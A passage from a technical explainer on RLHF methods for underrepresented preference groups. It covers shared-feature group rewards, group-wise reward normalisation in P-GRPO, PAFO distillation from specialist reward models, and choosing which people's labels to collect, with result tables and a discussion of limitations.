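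Max-min training fits each group's reward on that group's preference pairs alone. The estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so the reward for a group with 1% of the data has about ten times the error of one fitted on all the data. SharedRep-RLHF, an alternative from Mukherjee and colleagues, learns a set of features from everyone's pairs and gives each group its own weights on them, much as LoRe does for individual users. It then applies the max-min objective to the resulting group rewards.

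They tested it on film reviews and school maths problems. In the maths task, the majority mainly valued brevity and the minority mainly valued guiding questions, though both cared somewhat about correct answers. The table gives the minority's average score. Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on maths.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, max-min | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, max-min | Maths, SharedRep |
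|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On maths, they hurt slightly once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because there was then enough data to learn separate rewards. Max-min training did better on maths with a 1% minority than with 5%, which suggests that results vary more between training runs than the small published error bars indicate.

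Other people's choices can't show how a group blends the shared features, so if a group has supplied no pairs, its blend remains unknown however much data the others provide. The accompanying theory's guarantee is therefore too strong, since it has every group's estimation error shrinking with the total amount of data, whatever the group's own share. The earlier bound for PAL correctly includes a separate term for the number of choices from the new user.

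### Comparing responses within each group

Zhao and colleagues also mention P-GRPO, a 2026 method that changes the reinforcement learning step. It builds on group relative policy optimisation, in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and training compares each response's reward with the average for that set. The "group" in this name is the set of responses, not a group of people. P-GRPO adds normalisation by preference group. In its simplest form, normalising within a group $g$ of people replaces a reward $r$ with

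$$A = \frac{r - \mu_g}{s_g}$$

where $\mu_g$ and $s_g$ are the average and standard deviation of that group's rewards.

For example, suppose two responses for majority users have rewards of 1 and 5, and two for minority users have rewards of 2.8 and 3.2. Normalising with the average and standard deviation of all four rewards gives values of $A$ of about −1.4 and 1.4 for the majority, and −0.14 and 0.14 for the minority. The better minority response then has a tenth as much influence on the policy as the better majority response. Normalising within each group gives −1 and 1 for both groups.

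Normalisation corrects for differences in scale, but it can't correct a reward model that predicts the wrong preference. It also turns small errors into strong training signals when minority rewards are close together because the reward model captures little about these users' preferences.

### Combining specialists in one model

The specialist trained on minority pairs was much more accurate for the minority, and the general model was better for the majority. A developer could keep both, but would then need to know each new user's group. PAFO tries to combine them in one model:

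1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's pairs. This model acts as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on minority pairs to make the minority's specialist.
3. Make a third model, the student, starting from the minority's specialist.
4. For each training pair, take the reward gap $m_T$ from the specialist for that user's group, and train the student's gap $m_S$ to agree with it.

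The student's loss combines the recorded choices with the specialists' predictions:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{choices}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(m_T),\, \sigma(m_S)\big)$$

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the two predicted probabilities, which is lowest when they are equal. Training one model on another's predictions is called distillation.

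The student already learns from the recorded choices, but the specialists change how much each pair affects its training. Under the usual loss, a majority pair that the student predicts with 94% probability has a weight of 0.06, and a minority pair at 50% has a weight of 0.5, about eight times as much. With distillation, the weight is the difference between the specialist's probability and the student's. If the specialists give 95% and 90%, the weights become 0.01 and 0.4, so the minority pair now has forty times the weight of the majority pair. Once the student predicts a majority pair as well as the specialist does, that pair no longer affects training.

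| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF, the starting point | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Distilling only the majority specialist | 71.3% | 90.3% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuning instead of distillation | 73.7% | 89.5% | 67.4% | 77.8% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
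| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO was more accurate than its starting point for both groups on both datasets, which Zhao and colleagues call a Pareto improvement. The minority's gain is clearest on DSP. On PersonalLLM, PAFO predicted 14 more of the 300 minority pairs than P-RLHF, but only five more than mild reweighting, so it may have no real advantage over that simpler method there. PAFO recovered less than a third of the specialist's gain on PersonalLLM and a little over a third on DSP.

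In Zhao and colleagues' job-hunt example, the user likes the literature style and chose the verse over the list. P-RLHF scored the verse 3.77 below the list, which implies a 2% probability that the user would choose the verse. PAFO scored the verse 0.66 above the list, which implies a 66% probability.

The theory behind PAFO doesn't guarantee that every group gains. It assumes that each specialist is at least as confident as the student about every recorded choice, and it requires an error term to be small. PAFO also needs two more rounds of training than P-RLHF, although only one model remains at the end. All the test users were again seen in training, so PAFO's accuracy for minority users who arrive later is unknown.

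### Choosing whom to ask

The remedies so far use whatever data a developer already has. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) addresses which data to collect. Language models can cheaply guess people's choices from written profiles, but the guesses are better for some people than for others. A developer who can afford only a limited number of human answers must therefore decide whose choices to check.

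Ding and colleagues give each person $i$ a utility $U_i$, which is one minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. An answer from the person reduces the error on that comparison to zero. The method chooses questions to maximise

$$J = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $w_i$ can give extra weight to a chosen group. When $\rho = 1$, only the weighted average matters. As $\rho$ becomes more negative, the poorly represented count for more, and in the extreme the objective becomes max-min. With $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the values in the main experiment, a small improvement for someone with a utility of 0.6 is worth over four times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. This offers a compromise between serving the average user and letting the worst-off person decide everything.

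The developer doesn't know the errors before asking, so the method estimates them from other language models. If the main model gives response A a probability of $p$ and the others give it an average of $\mu$, the estimated error is

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

With $p = 0.9$, the estimate is 0.09 if the other models agree and 0.49 if they give A only 40%. The method repeatedly picks the question with the largest estimated gain, and Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best set of questions for the estimated objective.

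Checking 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average predictive performance between policies trained only on guesses and those trained only on correct labels. The method did better than picking the same number of questions at random, for both seen and unseen people. However, the preferences were simulated, and stored labels replaced human answers. The group given extra weight was a random 10% of people, so this result doesn't show what happens to people with rare preferences.

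The method could fail to correct a minority preference that every language model misjudges in the same way. Suppose the main model and all the others give A a probability of 90%, but the person would choose it only 10% of the time. The estimated error is only 0.09, although the true error is 0.73, so the method is unlikely to ask about it. It would ask many more questions of someone known to answer at random, whose estimated error is at least 0.25 on every question, even though their answers contain no preference to learn.

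### Which remedies need group labels

Most of these methods assume that the developer can say who belongs to the minority, at least during training.

| Remedy | Information needed about users in training |
|---|---|
| Reweighting | whether each user is in the minority |
| Max-min training | which choices come from the same person, and the number of groups |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | a group for each pair |
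| SharedRep-RLHF | a group for each user, known or found by clustering |
| P-GRPO | a preference group for each user |
| PAFO | a group for each user, but none after training |
| Choosing whom to ask | a profile of each person, and a group only if one gets extra weight |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the simulation supplied the labels. A developer with real users would have to estimate support rates, and the errors would probably be largest for users who have made few choices and have unusual tastes.

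Clustering can replace labels when groups are large and distinct, as the two in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment were. It is less dependable for the people these remedies are meant to help, because a small group can end up inside a larger cluster, just as it can share a codeword with the majority. Max-min training would then protect the cluster's average member. Meta Reward Modeling avoids groups by giving more weight to individual users with high losses, but it needs a way to keep careless users from getting most of that weight. Repeating a few questions would help, because someone with an unusual preference should repeat their answer more often than someone who answers at random.
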